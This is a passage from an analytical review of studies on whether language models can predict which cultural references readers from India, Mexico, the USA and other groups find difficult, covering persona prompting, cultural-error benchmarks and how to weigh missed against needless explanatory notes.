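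In one of their examples, four women rated a comment about laws on women's bodies. Two found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale and one found it very offensive. When the prompt described a woman, Llama 70B gave "not offensive at all" a probability of 84%, up from 0% with no profile. The profile led the model to strongly favour one answer, even though the women disagreed.

### The overlap between fiction and non-fiction lists

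If GPT-4o took genre into account, its lists for fiction and non-fiction readers from the same country should differ roughly as much as the readers' own marks do. In all three countries, GPT-4o's two lists overlapped more than the marks did. Saha and colleagues treat this as a strength because they see it as a sign that the model generalises and covers more than a group of 50 readers could.

The overlap could also mean that GPT-4o mostly ignored the genre. The two prompts for a country were identical except for the reader's favourite genre, and a temperature of 0 left almost no random variation to make the lists differ.

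The readers' marks, by contrast, contain a lot of random variation. If fiction and non-fiction readers found exactly the same items difficult, and each person marked each of these items with a probability of 0.4, only 47% of the items marked by either group would appear on both lists with two readers per group, and 77% with four. A low overlap between the readers' marks is therefore poor evidence that genre matters, and the comparison does little to show whether GPT-4o should have adapted more.

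Researchers could split one country's fiction readers at random and measure how much the halves overlap, which would show how much of the difference between genres is noise. They could also reword the fiction prompt without changing its meaning. If the rewording changes GPT-4o's list as much as switching to non-fiction does, the model is probably not adapting to genre in any useful way.

### Guessing the country from the marks

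Pandey and colleagues reversed the task by showing models the spans that a reader had found difficult and asking which country the reader came from. They call this method inverse sociodemographic prompting. It is easier than generating a list of difficult spans, because a review contains thousands of possible spans and there are only six ways to rank India, Mexico and the USA.

They expected models to do better with simulated readers than with real ones. Models trained on similar text probably share stereotypes, so an Indian reader simulated by one model should fit another model's stereotype more closely than a real Indian reader does.

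In the first phase of the experiment, GPT-4o and three smaller models (Aya 23, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1) listed the spans that readers from each country would find difficult, using almost the same prompt as the original study. In the second phase, each model received spans picked out by either real readers or one of the four models, and ranked the three countries by how unfamiliar the spans would be to readers there. Pandey and colleagues repeated each prompt five times with the countries in random order, in case a model favoured whichever came first.

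They scored the rankings by mean reciprocal rank:

MRR = (1/*N*) × Σ (1 / rank of the correct country)

A model earns 1 for putting the correct country first, 1/2 for putting it second and 1/3 for putting it third. *N* is the number of rankings. Random guessing averages (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) / 3, or about 0.61, so a score near that may reflect no skill, even if it sounds respectable.

| Spans the model saw | GPT-4o | Aya, Gemma and Llama |
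|---|---|---|
| All marks by one country's readers in one review | Better with real readers | Mostly better with simulated readers |
| One reader's marks in one review | Better with real readers, by a wider margin over its own simulations | Mostly better with simulated readers |
| One reader's marks in all reviews | Near chance, best with its own simulations | Near chance |

With real readers' spans, almost all the models scored above chance on average. GPT-4o had the highest average when it saw marks from a single review. In that setting, it also did better with real readers' spans than with any model's simulations, including its own, which contradicts the researchers' hypothesis. These results suggest that GPT-4o has some information about what actually puzzles people in the three countries.

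The smaller models fit the hypothesis better. Gemma and Llama did particularly well with the lists that GPT-4o generated. So those lists must differ by country in ways that other models can detect, which is evidence against the idea that GPT-4o's output doesn't depend on the country it is given. Pandey and colleagues conjecture that GPT-4o produces stereotypes when it simulates readers, and that the smaller models may have been trained on text written by GPT models. Neither conjecture explains very well why GPT-4o did worse than the smaller models on its own lists.

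The four models also agreed with one another about what readers would find difficult more than real readers agreed among themselves, and agreement within each group was higher than agreement between the models and the readers. Pandey and colleagues suggest that the models may be producing stereotypes, and point to the needless flags on "FDA" and the missed "home run". But the simulation prompt contained only the reader's country and genre, so the models did not have the other marks that showed which readers knew American culture. Even good predictions for a typical person will also vary less than the marks of real individuals.

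The differences between models are uncertain. With real readers' marks grouped by country, no model was significantly better than another. With one reader's marks in one review, GPT-4o significantly outperformed Llama but not Aya or Gemma. The published tests compare models given the same spans, so they don't test the main finding, the difference between real and simulated readers for a given model. The p-values are also consistent with samples of only six paired scores, which were probably repeated runs on the same data rather than independent groups of readers.

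It's also surprising that scores fell to near chance when models were given everything a person had marked, which is more evidence than a single review. Pandey and colleagues take the result as a limit on personalisation. That is plausible, given how much individuals vary, but the mix of readers complicates the comparison. If the test included all 8 Indian, 22 Mexican and 20 American readers, a model that always ranked Mexico first, the USA second and India third would score 0.69 without using the spans, while one that always ranked India first, Mexico second and the USA third would score 0.51. A model that tends to favour one country could therefore score above or below chance (0.61) for reasons unrelated to skill.

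The wording of the task can also penalize sensible answers. Models had to rank countries by how unfamiliar the spans were to readers there, so a model that correctly places Muir Woods in California should rank the USA last. If an American reader has marked Muir Woods, this ranking gets the lowest possible score.

### Does better alignment flatten people?

Studies of values have larger samples than the book reviews. They measure what people believe, not what they fail to understand, but they can show whether a model given a person's profile predicts that person's values or only those typical of their group.

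In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven models using 1,000 respondents to the World Values Survey. A profile with details such as age, education and occupation made five of the models more accurate, but it also moved their answers towards the middle of each demographic group. For 80.8% of people, GPT-5.1's answers were closer to the group's centre than the respondent's own answers were. The figure was about 50% when the researchers replaced the model's answers with those of another person from the same group.

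Calling this "stereotyping" overstates the evidence of a fault. When a model has no information about someone except their group, an answer near the middle of that group is usually the best guess. The behavior becomes a problem when the model has better information about the person and still gives the group's answer.

The researchers also replaced the profile with a conversation in which the user's traits came up gradually. GPT-5.1's figure fell from 80.8% to 32.4%, meaning it relied less on the group, but its answers did not become more accurate. Their correlation with the individual respondents' answers was 0.61 with a profile, 0.58 with no information about the user, and 0.54 or 0.57 with a conversation, depending on the topic.

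Fine-tuning, or further training, can improve a model's predictions of a group's survey answers. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, asked models for the most common answer in Singaporean subgroups, such as Malays aged 55 to 64. GPT-4.1 was right 57.4% of the time. The researchers then fine-tuned seven small open models on the answers of 50 subgroups. The models' average accuracy on 48 new combinations of traits rose from 45.0% to 62.4%.

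The new combinations were easier than they sound, because the training data covered all 214 test questions. On 49 of them, every subgroup had the same most common answer. A model could therefore improve considerably by learning how Singaporeans in general answer each question. The gains carried over only slightly to free-form answers. When another model judged how well these answers reflected a subgroup's values, the trained models' win rate against GPT-4.1 rose by an average of 2.2 percentage points.

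The effect of training on fairness depended on the measure. Before training, accuracy for the worst-served subgroup was 24.0% lower than for the best-served one, and afterwards 17.9% lower. But the relative gap in the size of errors grew from 28.0% to 33.6%. Tan and colleagues conclude that training can widen disparities even when the data represents subgroups evenly.

The detailed results for age and ethnicity are more reassuring. The average error for the worst-served subgroup, Malays aged 55 to 64, fell from 0.313 to 0.215 of the answer scale, while the lowest error for any subgroup fell from 0.232 to 0.145. The absolute gap narrowed slightly, from 0.081 to 0.070, but the relative gap widened because all the errors were smaller. This subgroup also had the second-lowest accuracy before training and gained the least from it.

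In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned six small models on survey answers from 14 countries, then tested them on other respondents. Alignment, the average similarity between a model's answers and those of the people it was simulating, rose by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100. But diversity, the average difference between a model's answers for people from different countries, fell sharply.

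| | People | Models before training | Models after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity score | 37.9 | 17.5 to 31.2 | Below 11 |
| Answers that match the most common human choice | 50% | 39% to 42% | 46% to 58% |
| Average number of different answers per question | 3.61 | 2.06 to 2.66 | 1.06 to 1.71 |

Among respondents, 53.8% said they trusted people of another nationality somewhat, but nearly all the trained models answered "do not trust very much" every time, whichever person they were simulating. For one Nigerian profile, alignment fell for every family of models, in the worst case from 51.5 to 37.6.

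The study tested only one kind of fine-tuning, on models with at most nine billion parameters, so larger models or other methods may lose less diversity. But the study shows why an average score is a poor target for a reading assistant. A developer who trained the assistant to match the most common marks in each country could raise its score while removing notes that only a minority of readers need.

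### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge?

A model might write a poor list of notes because it lacks information about what puzzles readers in a given country, or because it has that information but doesn't use it. In the second case, a better prompt might fix the problem.

Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, used units of measurement to separate inferring a user's cultural context from applying it. They wrote conversations containing clues to the user's country, such as a French shop or the format of a phone number. The user then asked about a picture, for example what temperature a thermometer showed. A French user should get the answer in Celsius and an American in Fahrenheit.

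After one clue, the best models from four families could name the user's country about 80% of the time when asked, and after two they were almost always right. Yet they used the correct unit much less often, even though the prompt included an instruction to suit the user's cultural background. Telling the models to work out the user's background before answering removed most of this gap, especially for the larger models.

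Units are an easy case because nearly everyone in a country uses the same ones, but other tasks show a similar pattern. In *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-8B could recognise a taboo and still violate it when a question only implied the taboo. *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (2026) is closer to the reading assistant because it deals with CSIs. It describes a model that chose the right meaning of a CSI in a multiple-choice question but mistranslated it. Several models translated better when they first identified and explained the CSIs in a sentence.

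*Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) examines the internal activity of Gemma 2, one of the models that Pandey and colleagues tested. A simple classifier trained on this activity identified which of 22 countries a statement was about with modest accuracy, though far above the chance level of 4.5%. This shows that the model represents information about countries, but not that it uses the information when it answers.

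Other results suggest that models lack the knowledge itself. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) tested models on the culture of the Igbo people of Nigeria. Many did well on multiple-choice questions but badly on open-ended ones, and most did no better in English than in Igbo. The paper concludes that the models haven't learned Igbo culture in any language. The English results rule out poor Igbo as the main explanation, but a model that can pick the right answer from a list and can't produce it unprompted may have some knowledge it fails to use.

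In the study of everyday norms, the models understated how much norms differ between societies. Prompting them in the local language removed between 22% and 69% of the shortfall, so some of the variation was available to the models but didn't appear in English. Accuracy improved only modestly, however, so the models may lack the rest.

For a reading assistant, the answer probably depends on the kind of knowledge needed. Deciding whether an Indian non-fiction reader needs a note on "home run" requires knowing what the phrase means, that baseball is a minor sport in India, and roughly how many such readers have come across the phrase anyway. GPT-4o very likely has the first two pieces of information, and its above-chance guesses from real readers' marks suggest that it has useful knowledge of differences between countries, though it may not use that knowledge consistently. None of these studies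 shows that it can estimate how many readers know a phrase. Such estimates are probably hardest for a genre within a country, because few people write about what non-fiction readers in India don't recognise.

The original prompt may have made it harder for GPT-4o to use its knowledge, because the model had to list the difficult items before rating how familiar they were. Researchers could reverse the order by having GPT-4o first estimate what share of the reader's group knows each phrase, then choose what to flag. If the new flags matched the readers' marks better, that would mean GPT-4o had knowledge it wasn't using with the original prompt. If they didn't, and the estimates bore little relation to how many people marked each phrase, GPT-4o more likely lacked the knowledge.

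## Do newer models and other tasks show the same unevenness?

No published study appears to have measured precision and recall by reader group on the Goodreads reviews for a model newer than GPT-4o. Pandey and colleagues reused the reviews in 2026, but for a different task and with GPT-4o and three smaller models of about the same age.

Evidence on newer models therefore comes from other tests. Their results are uneven, but they don't show a consistent advantage for Americans or for the West, and some of the largest gaps are probably due more to the test than to the model.

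### What the other tests ask

Four studies come closest to the question. *JuICE* (2026) tests whether models can find cultural mistakes in AI-written text about four countries. Ochieng and colleagues compare AI judges' ratings of stories about five African communities with local people's ratings. *Strangers in a new culture see only what they know* (Weng, Alzughbi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether GPT-4o notices when people from different countries violate each other's expectations. *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (Ki, Rudinger and colleagues, 2025) tests small open models on etiquette in 75 countries.

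| Study | The model's task | Source of the right answers | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saha and colleagues | Predict which references a reader will find difficult | Readers' own marks | Three countries, two genre preferences |
| *JuICE* | Mark cultural and language errors in a text | Native speakers, helped by two models | Four countries |
| Ochieng and colleagues | Rate a story's cultural fit and mark the relevant spans | Members of each community | Five communities |
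| Weng and colleagues | Decide whether an exchange breaks a cultural norm | The researchers | Pairs of nationalities, ages and genders |
| Ki and colleagues | Decide whether behaviour fits a country's etiquette | A dataset based on a guide to cultures | Eight cultural regions |

Only the Goodreads study tests whether a model can identify what a reader doesn't know. The others mostly test whether it has a cultural insider's knowledge. For example, an AI-written story in *JuICE* calls the scent of jasmine a harbinger of peace, but Indonesians associate it with spirits and death. A model has to recognize the Indonesian association to pass that test, but to help an American with an Indonesian novel, it also has to predict that the American doesn't know it.

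A model that fails these tests will therefore probably fail as a reading assistant for the same material, but passing them doesn't show that it would succeed.

If a model knows little about Xichangana culture in Mozambique, its poor reading help may hurt outsiders trying to understand a Mozambican text more than it hurts Xichangana readers.

*XCR-Bench* (Kabir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark that is closer in subject, uses 4,900 parallel sentences and 1,098 CSIs to test whether models can identify such items and adapt them for another culture. But a list of items that belong to a culture does not show which ones a given reader needs explained.

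### How much newer models miss

*JuICE* is the most detailed of these tests. Like the Goodreads study, it tested whether models could find spans that people had highlighted. Its researchers, from KAIST in South Korea, Google and Gadjah Mada University in Indonesia, had three models write 1,050 responses to everyday requests for stories, creative ideas and advice. The responses concerned the USA, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. Those about the USA were in English, and the others were in English or the country's main language.

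The researchers then recruited 44 native speakers and collected errors in two stages:

1. Two people from the country concerned independently highlighted anything in a response that seemed culturally or linguistically wrong. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 did the same.
2. Each person checked the errors that the other person and the two models had found. An error stayed in the dataset only if every person who checked it agreed.

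This left 7,470 error spans, against which the researchers scored a set of mostly newer models. A model's span counted as a match if its word overlap with a reference span (the words they share divided by all the words in either) was above 0.2. The main score was F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
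| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.43 |

GPT-4o's scores on the book reviews give an F1 of about 0.56, higher than any of these. The task and the matching rule are both different, so the gap doesn't mean that newer models are worse.

The precision scores are probably too low. In the second stage, people accepted between 84% and 93% of the errors that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 flagged, depending on the country and language. Nobody checked the newer models' flags this way, so a real error that only Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged counts as a needless flag. Still, some of its extra flags may well be poor, since its scores imply eight or nine flags per response, compared with about five for Gemini 3 Pro in the first stage. People may also accept a model's flags too easily.

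Recall has the opposite problem and may be inflated, because earlier Google and OpenAI models found many of the reference errors and their successors may flag the same ones. Every model tested missed more than half of the errors that local people found. On those errors, Gemini 3 Flash had the highest recall, 0.48, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.46.

The models did best on simple language mistakes and false facts, and worst where a response left out something essential. The six best models had recall between 0.19 and 0.31 for such omissions. Many of the references in book reviews are names of people, places and books, which are more like facts, so *JuICE* may make newer models look worse than they would be as reading assistants. References that depend on connotation, like April in *The Waste Land*, would probably still be difficult.

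Models can do better than people at this kind of task. Lyndon Nixon tested three open models on 60 European Portuguese sentences, half of them culturally problematic, and the models detected the problems more accurately than non-expert participants did. But expert linguists had supplied the answers, so the result shows agreement with experts, whereas a reading assistant has to predict what non-experts find difficult.

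In the African study, people also struggled to agree on exactly which text to mark. Ochieng and colleagues had community members mark passages that affected how well a story fitted their culture, and compared those marks with the combined marks of AI judges.

| Comparison | F1 or agreement |
|---|---|
| Models and people, same words and same category | 0.09 |
| Models and people, overlapping words and same category | 0.22 |
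| Models and people, same category only | 0.46 |
| Two people, spans | 0.42 |
| Two people, categories | 0.67 |

The 0.46 looks slightly better than the 0.42 between people, but it ignores which words the model marked, so the closest human figure is the 0.67. The models agreed with people on which words to mark much less than people agreed with each other. This is partly because the models tended to mark whole sentences where people marked short phrases, which can change scores a lot without any disagreement about culture.

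### Why did the USA score lowest?

All 14 models in the *JuICE* breakdown by country, including those built specifically for Korean or Southeast Asian languages, had their lowest F1 for the USA. The average was 0.21 for the USA and 0.42 for responses about Bangladesh in Bengali. This is the opposite of what one might expect if models serve Americans best.

*JuICE* warns against using these scores to compare how well a model understands different cultures, because the errors differ in number and difficulty. About half of the American errors were subtler kinds, such as wrong connotations, compared with 36% of the Bengali errors. The American responses also contained far fewer errors (661 against 1,734), and this lower base rate by itself reduces precision.

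Another likely reason is who found the errors. Each share in the table below is the average number of errors that people marked in the first stage, divided by the total that people and models marked.

| Country and language | Share marked by people | Gemini 3.1 Pro, F1 | GPT-5.5, F1 | Claude Opus 4.7, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USA, English | 43% | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| Indonesia, Indonesian | 31% | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
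| Indonesia, English | 23% | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| South Korea, English | 22% | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| South Korea, Korean | 19% | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Bangladesh, Bengali | 15% | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Bangladesh, English | 11% | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The models scored lowest where people had supplied the largest share of the marks, and highest in the two settings where models had supplied most of them. So the scores for Bangladesh may largely show that newer models agree with older ones. The shares are rough because they date from before errors were checked and merged, and seven settings are too few to separate this explanation from the others. It would be better to compare countries by recall on the errors that people found. *JuICE* reports that recall only for all countries together, but its data is public, so someone could calculate it for each country.

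The annotators also differed by gender. 93% of the Bangladeshi annotators were men and 90% of the Korean annotators were women, and most in both groups were under 25. A gap between the two countries could therefore partly be a gap between young men and young women.

Comparing two models on the same country's errors is safer. Claude Opus 4.7 scored higher than Gemma 4 31B on responses in Bengali, with an F1 of 0.58 against 0.54, but lower on American responses, with 0.22 against 0.27. The ranking of models therefore depends on the country, and a developer who chose between these two by average score could pick the worse one for some users.

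When the researchers gave Gemma 4 definitions and examples of the error types, its recall improved more for some countries than for others. For English responses, recall rose from 0.40 to 0.48 for Bangladesh and from 0.33 to 0.40 for Indonesia, but only from 0.20 to 0.21 for the USA.

### When the number of raters decides the score

The African study provides data on how a model's precision falls when few people supply the reference, a problem that may also affect the American non-fiction readers. The number of community members who marked the stories ranged from two to six. The precision and recall here count only whether the category matched.

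| Community | People who marked | Spans they marked | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmaXhosa (South Africa) | 2 | 781 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Xichangana (Mozambique) | 4 | 1,089 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Hausa (Nigeria) | 3 | 1,684 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Kikuyu (Kenya) | 4 | 2,068 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Luo (Kenya) | 6 | 2,453 | 0.64 | 0.44 |

Precision rises with the number of spans that people marked. The models produced almost the same number of spans for the AmaXhosa and the Luo (1,630 and 1,636), but the two AmaXhosa raters marked less than a third as many as the six Luo raters. Without equal numbers of raters, readers can't safely conclude from the precision scores that the models understand Luo culture twice as well, or conclude the reverse from the recall scores.

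### A gap between nationalities that mostly disappears

Weng and colleagues report the largest difference. GPT-4o detected 75% of the norm violations when a Mexican wrote to a German, but none when the two people came from India and Mexico. They suggest that models trained mostly on European and North American text may overlook problems between people from other places.

The design of the test offers a simpler explanation. The researchers wrote eight short exchanges, four with a violation and four without, and varied the stated age, gender and nationality of both speakers to produce 512 versions. Half the exchanges were about power distance, or how far people accept unequal power. In one, a new employee questions a contract and a colleague replies that he would never doubt the human resources supervisor. The other half were about uncertainty avoidance, or discomfort with ambiguity. One of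 these was about whether to enter a competition with unclear rules.

A pair's nationalities determined which exchanges it appeared in. India and Mexico differ only in uncertainty avoidance on the scale the researchers used, so Indian–Mexican pairs appeared only in exchanges about uncertainty. GPT-4o did very badly on those exchanges whoever was speaking, detecting 6 of the 128 versions with a violation. At that rate, it would have about a 21% chance of detecting none of the 32 Indian–Mexican versions even if nationality made no difference.

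The exchanges about power distance allow a fairer comparison. The published percentages work out as follows:

- USA and India: 22 of 32 violations detected (69%)
- Germany and Mexico: 21 of 32 (66%)
- USA and Mexico, and Germany and India, together: 43 of 64 (67%)

These rates are nearly identical, so the study provides little evidence that GPT-4o treats nationalities unequally. But it is too small to rule out unequal treatment, because all these versions come from only two exchanges. No one from the four countries confirmed that the exchanges would offend anybody, either. In one supposed violation, a colleague says "You shouldn't be so worried about it" to someone nervous about pitching an idea.

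GPT-4o also flagged far less readily here than in the Goodreads study of book reviews, where it flagged more items than readers did. It flagged only 93 of the 512 versions, and 92 of those flags were correct, but it missed 64% of the violations. Its balance between needless flags and misses evidently depends on the task and the prompt, so its recall of 0.65 on book reviews can't be used to predict how much it would miss elsewhere.

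### Equal scores that hide a failure

Ochieng and colleagues also asked 19 community members to score whole stories from 0 to 100 for cultural alignment. Each of the 199 stories had four pictures with text and followed someone managing diabetes in everyday life. Five AI judges, including GPT-5.5, scored the same stories with the same instructions.

| Community | People's average score | Correlation between judges and people | Judges' average minus people's |
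|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 57 | 0.67 to 0.80 | +1 to +7 |
| AmaXhosa | 63 | 0.26 to 0.40 | −1 to +15 |
| Kikuyu | 76 | 0.50 to 0.64 | −16 to −2 |
| Luo | 66 | 0.82 to 0.89 | −6 to +6 |
| Xichangana | 25 | 0.39 to 0.51 | +36 to +45 |

The correlation measures whether a judge gives higher scores to the stories that people prefer. All five judges did this very well for the Luo. For the AmaXhosa, no correlation was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, but 40 stories could easily be too few to detect a weak one.

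Having only two AmaXhosa raters doesn't explain why the judges' correlation with human ratings was lower for the AmaXhosa than for the Luo. Random disagreement between raters limits how high any correlation can be, but the agreement figures that Ochieng and colleagues report imply a limit of roughly 0.88 for the AmaXhosa and 0.95 for the Luo. The judges came close to the limit for the Luo but fell far below it for the AmaXhosa.

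GPT-5.5 also failed to distinguish between the communities in its average scores. It gave all five between 60 and 63, as calculated by adding its errors back to the people's averages, while the Xichangana representatives gave their stories 25. A developer who looked only at GPT-5.5's scores would conclude that the stories suited every community equally well.

Some of this gap may come from differences in how strictly people rated, because each person rated only their own community's stories. But the Xichangana representatives had specific complaints. The stories were in fluent Portuguese, but one representative said they used the gerund the way Brazilians do. Another objected to a character who wore a hat during a hospital consultation, which is disrespectful in Mozambique. Others found stories with no cultural details.

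GPT-5.5's average score for the AmaXhosa was exactly right, but its scores for individual stories had a correlation of only 0.28 with people's. For the Xichangana, the correlation was higher, at 0.51, but the average was 36 points too high. The model therefore served the AmaXhosa worse if the user wants to choose the best of several stories, and the Xichangana worse if the user wants to know whether any of them is good enough.

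GPT-4o's similar scores across countries are less likely to mislead in this way, because they already come from comparison with readers.

### Gaps in what models know

Ki and colleagues measured parity directly. They defined it for each cultural region as the model's accuracy there divided by its accuracy in the region where it does best, which was usually the English-speaking one:

parity = accuracy for the group / accuracy for the best-served group

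The models read short stories about social situations and decided whether a character's behaviour followed local etiquette, broke it or did neither. The researchers tested the models without help, then with the relevant rule of etiquette in the prompt. They also had two models debate each case with the rule available, and a larger model settled disagreements.

| Cultural region | Parity, no rule | Parity, with rule | Parity, with rule and debate |
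|---|---|---|---|
| African-Islamic | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Orthodox Europe | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Latin America | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| West and South Asia | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Confucian | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Most of the improvement in parity came from giving the models the rule, although the paper emphasises the debate. The rule's effect suggests that the original gap came largely from missing or unused knowledge. Debate added more to overall accuracy than to parity. Accuracy rose from about 49% with no rule to 67% with one and 76% after a debate, but the larger model reached 79% without debate.

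The ratio understates the original gap because guessing already gets about a third of the answers right. A parity of 0.82 corresponds to roughly 44% accuracy for the African-Islamic region and 54% for the English-speaking one, which are 11 and 21 points above guessing. The gaps that remain after debate are too small to interpret with confidence, since there were only about 330 stories per region on average and a difference of four points could be chance.

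Outside information reduced the inequality, which is encouraging for reading assistants. A developer could connect an assistant to reference works on Indian or Mexican culture. But the models in this test received exactly the rule they needed, whereas an assistant would have to find the rule itself and also estimate what its readers already know.

*Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025) found that models sometimes knew more about India, China and Japan than about Germany or Spain, so the gaps don't always favour Western countries. But models generally answered best in English and other Western languages, even when a question was about a country where people speak another language. For Korea and Indonesia, *JuICE* found that models caught a larger share of the errors in English responses than in local-language ones. The Goodreads reviews were all in English, so the results may overstate how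 well models help Indian and Mexican readers with reviews in other languages, such as Spanish.

Country averages can also hide gaps within a country. *Common to Whom?* asked models questions about everyday life in India without naming a region, and had them choose among answers from different regions. GPT-5.2 chose the answer from Central India 1.4 times as often as chance would predict, while most models chose answers from the west and east too rarely. The paper attributes this partly to the amount of Hindi text online and to Bollywood. An assistant with the same bias might treat a reference from Hindi-language media as familiar to every Indian reader, and not explain it to someone in the east who doesn't know it. The Goodreads study had eight Indian readers, too few to detect this.

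### Is there any evidence on genre?

None of these studies groups people by what they like to read, so none confirms or contradicts the drop for American non-fiction readers. Pandey and colleagues had suitable readers for such a test, but they asked models to guess each reader's country rather than their favourite genre.

*JuICE* includes stories, creative ideas and practical advice, but reports no separate scores for them. Anyone could calculate these scores from the public data. They would show whether models find errors more easily in fiction than in advice, but not whether a model understands what a fiction lover doesn't know about a non-fiction book.

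Weng and colleagues provide the closest evidence that traits other than nationality matter. GPT-4o detected 47% of violations when both speakers were aged 40 to 59, but only 25% when someone aged 18 to 25 wrote to someone aged 40 to 59. Unlike the nationalities, the ages appeared equally often with every exchange, so the wording can't explain the difference. The result comes from only four exchanges with a violation, two of which GPT-4o almost never detected. Still, it suggests that a model's performance can change with a personal detail that should make no difference, and a test that compares only countries would miss this.

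## Which mistakes hurt readers more, and is a group label enough to avoid them?

A miss is usually worse than a needless flag, because a reader who misunderstands a reference may never realise it. Needless flags still matter, since GPT-4o made almost twice as many of them as misses. Knowing a reader's country can reduce both mistakes, but only partly, because people from the same country struggle with different references. An assistant that starts with a group label and then learns from the individual reader should do better, although there is little evidence yet that this improves readers' understanding.

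### What a miss costs

A reader who notices an unfamiliar word can look it up. The more serious misses are references that a reader misinterprets by relying on their own culture's assumptions.

In *A cross-cultural perspective on reading comprehension* (Steffensen, Jogdeo and Anderson, 1978), Indians and Americans read two passages, one about a typical Indian wedding and one about a typical American wedding. According to a summary in *Cultural Schemata and Reading Comprehension* (Reynolds, Taylor and colleagues, 1981), both groups read the passage about their own culture faster, remembered more of it, and distorted the foreign one more. Because both groups read both passages, the effect can't be due to one passage being harder.

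Reynolds and colleagues found a similar effect within one country. They gave 186 American eighth-graders a letter in which a boy describes trading insults in the school lunch queue. The letter mentions "the dozens", a game of ritual insults most common among Black boys. White students more often described the scene as a fight. Black students more often described it as verbal play, though they often took it for a fight too. An assistant that knew only the students' country would have given them all the same notes.

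GPT-4o's recall of 0.65 doesn't include this kind of miss, because the Goodreads readers could mark only what they knew they didn't understand. A student who confidently misread the letter as a fight would have marked nothing, and if a model explained "the dozens" to that student, the scoring would count the explanation as needless.

### What a needless flag costs

One unnecessary note does a reader little harm, but many can become tiresome, or condescending if the assistant seems to choose them based on the reader's nationality.

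Badly placed highlights can also harm comprehension. They did so in experiments with college students, though in later experiments the effect disappeared when students followed the text with a finger or used a highlighter themselves.

How much a mistake hurts depends on the reader. In *De-jargonizing Science for Journalists with GPT-4*, Nishal, Lee and Diakopoulos (2024) had GPT-4 pick out the jargon in 64 scientific abstracts for two of the paper's authors, who had different expertise. GPT-4 flagged too many terms for both readers and never returned an empty list, even when a reader had found nothing difficult. The researchers expect the extra flags to be noise for advanced readers but possibly useful for reporters who are new to a field.

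Help can improve a reader's interpretation without making reading more enjoyable. Zhi and So (2026), in *What Does AI Do for Cultural Interpretation?*, randomly assigned 400 people to interpret poems with no AI interpretation, one or several. A single interpretation improved performance and enjoyment, while several improved only performance. The result may not apply to a reading assistant, because a note on a name is less intrusive than an interpretation of a poem. But precision and recall would not show whether an assistant's notes affected enjoyment.

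### Weighing one mistake against the other

Suppose a needless flag costs a reader 1 unit and a miss costs *k* units. If a share *p* of readers need a certain note, showing it to everyone costs 1 − *p* per reader on average, and leaving it out costs *k* × *p*. The note is therefore worth showing when:

*p* > 1 / (1 + *k*)

If a missing explanation is as bad as an unnecessary one, the assistant should explain only what at least half the group needs explained. If a missing explanation is four times as bad, it should explain anything that more than 20% of the group needs explained.

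For every 100 items that readers marked, GPT-4o explained 65 and added about 68 needless flags. By the same reasoning, using it is better than having no assistant only if a miss hurts readers at least slightly more than a needless flag does. Most readers would probably accept that trade, but an individual needs fewer of the notes than the whole group does, so a miss would have to hurt that reader even more for GPT-4o to be worth using.

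A weighted F-score builds this choice into a single number:

F_β = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

Here one miss counts as much as β² needless flags. The table applies three weights to GPT-4o's scores on the book reviews and to two newer models' scores on the JuICE test of cultural errors.

| β | Weight of one miss | GPT-4o, book reviews | Gemini 3.1 Pro, JuICE | Claude Opus 4.7, JuICE |
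|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | A quarter of a needless flag | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 1 | One needless flag | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| 2 | Four needless flags | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.39 |

GPT-4o's score rises with β because its recall is higher than its precision. The weight can also change which model scores higher. Claude Opus 4.7 is slightly ahead when precision counts more, but far behind when recall counts more.

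Nishal and colleagues chose β = 2 because they thought readers would rather see too many explanations than too few. GPT-4's median recall was 0.68 and its median precision 0.33, for a median F2 of 0.55. Setting β to 2 is reasonable for a reporter who has to understand an abstract, but a lower value may be better for someone reading book reviews for fun, and a higher one for someone reading a medical leaflet. Using a single β for everyone can also hide unequal service if misses harm one group more than another.

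### Should testers measure flags or understanding?

The main reasons to use precision and recall are practical. Once readers have marked the texts, testers can score any number of models with almost no extra work and see exactly which references each one missed.

A correct flag may still not help the reader. GPT-4's definitions in the jargon study were about 93% to 97% accurate, depending on the method, but the errors could mislead. For example, GPT-4 described the dataset CodeContests as a type of event. A reader might also understand the review without a note, or still not understand it with one.

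Comprehension tests measure the benefit of simplification directly. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 4,563 people to read original texts, versions simplified by Google's Gemini, or both. People answered 48.2% of multiple-choice questions correctly with the simplified text and 44.3% with the original. The gain was 14.6 percentage points for biomedical articles and much smaller for other subjects.

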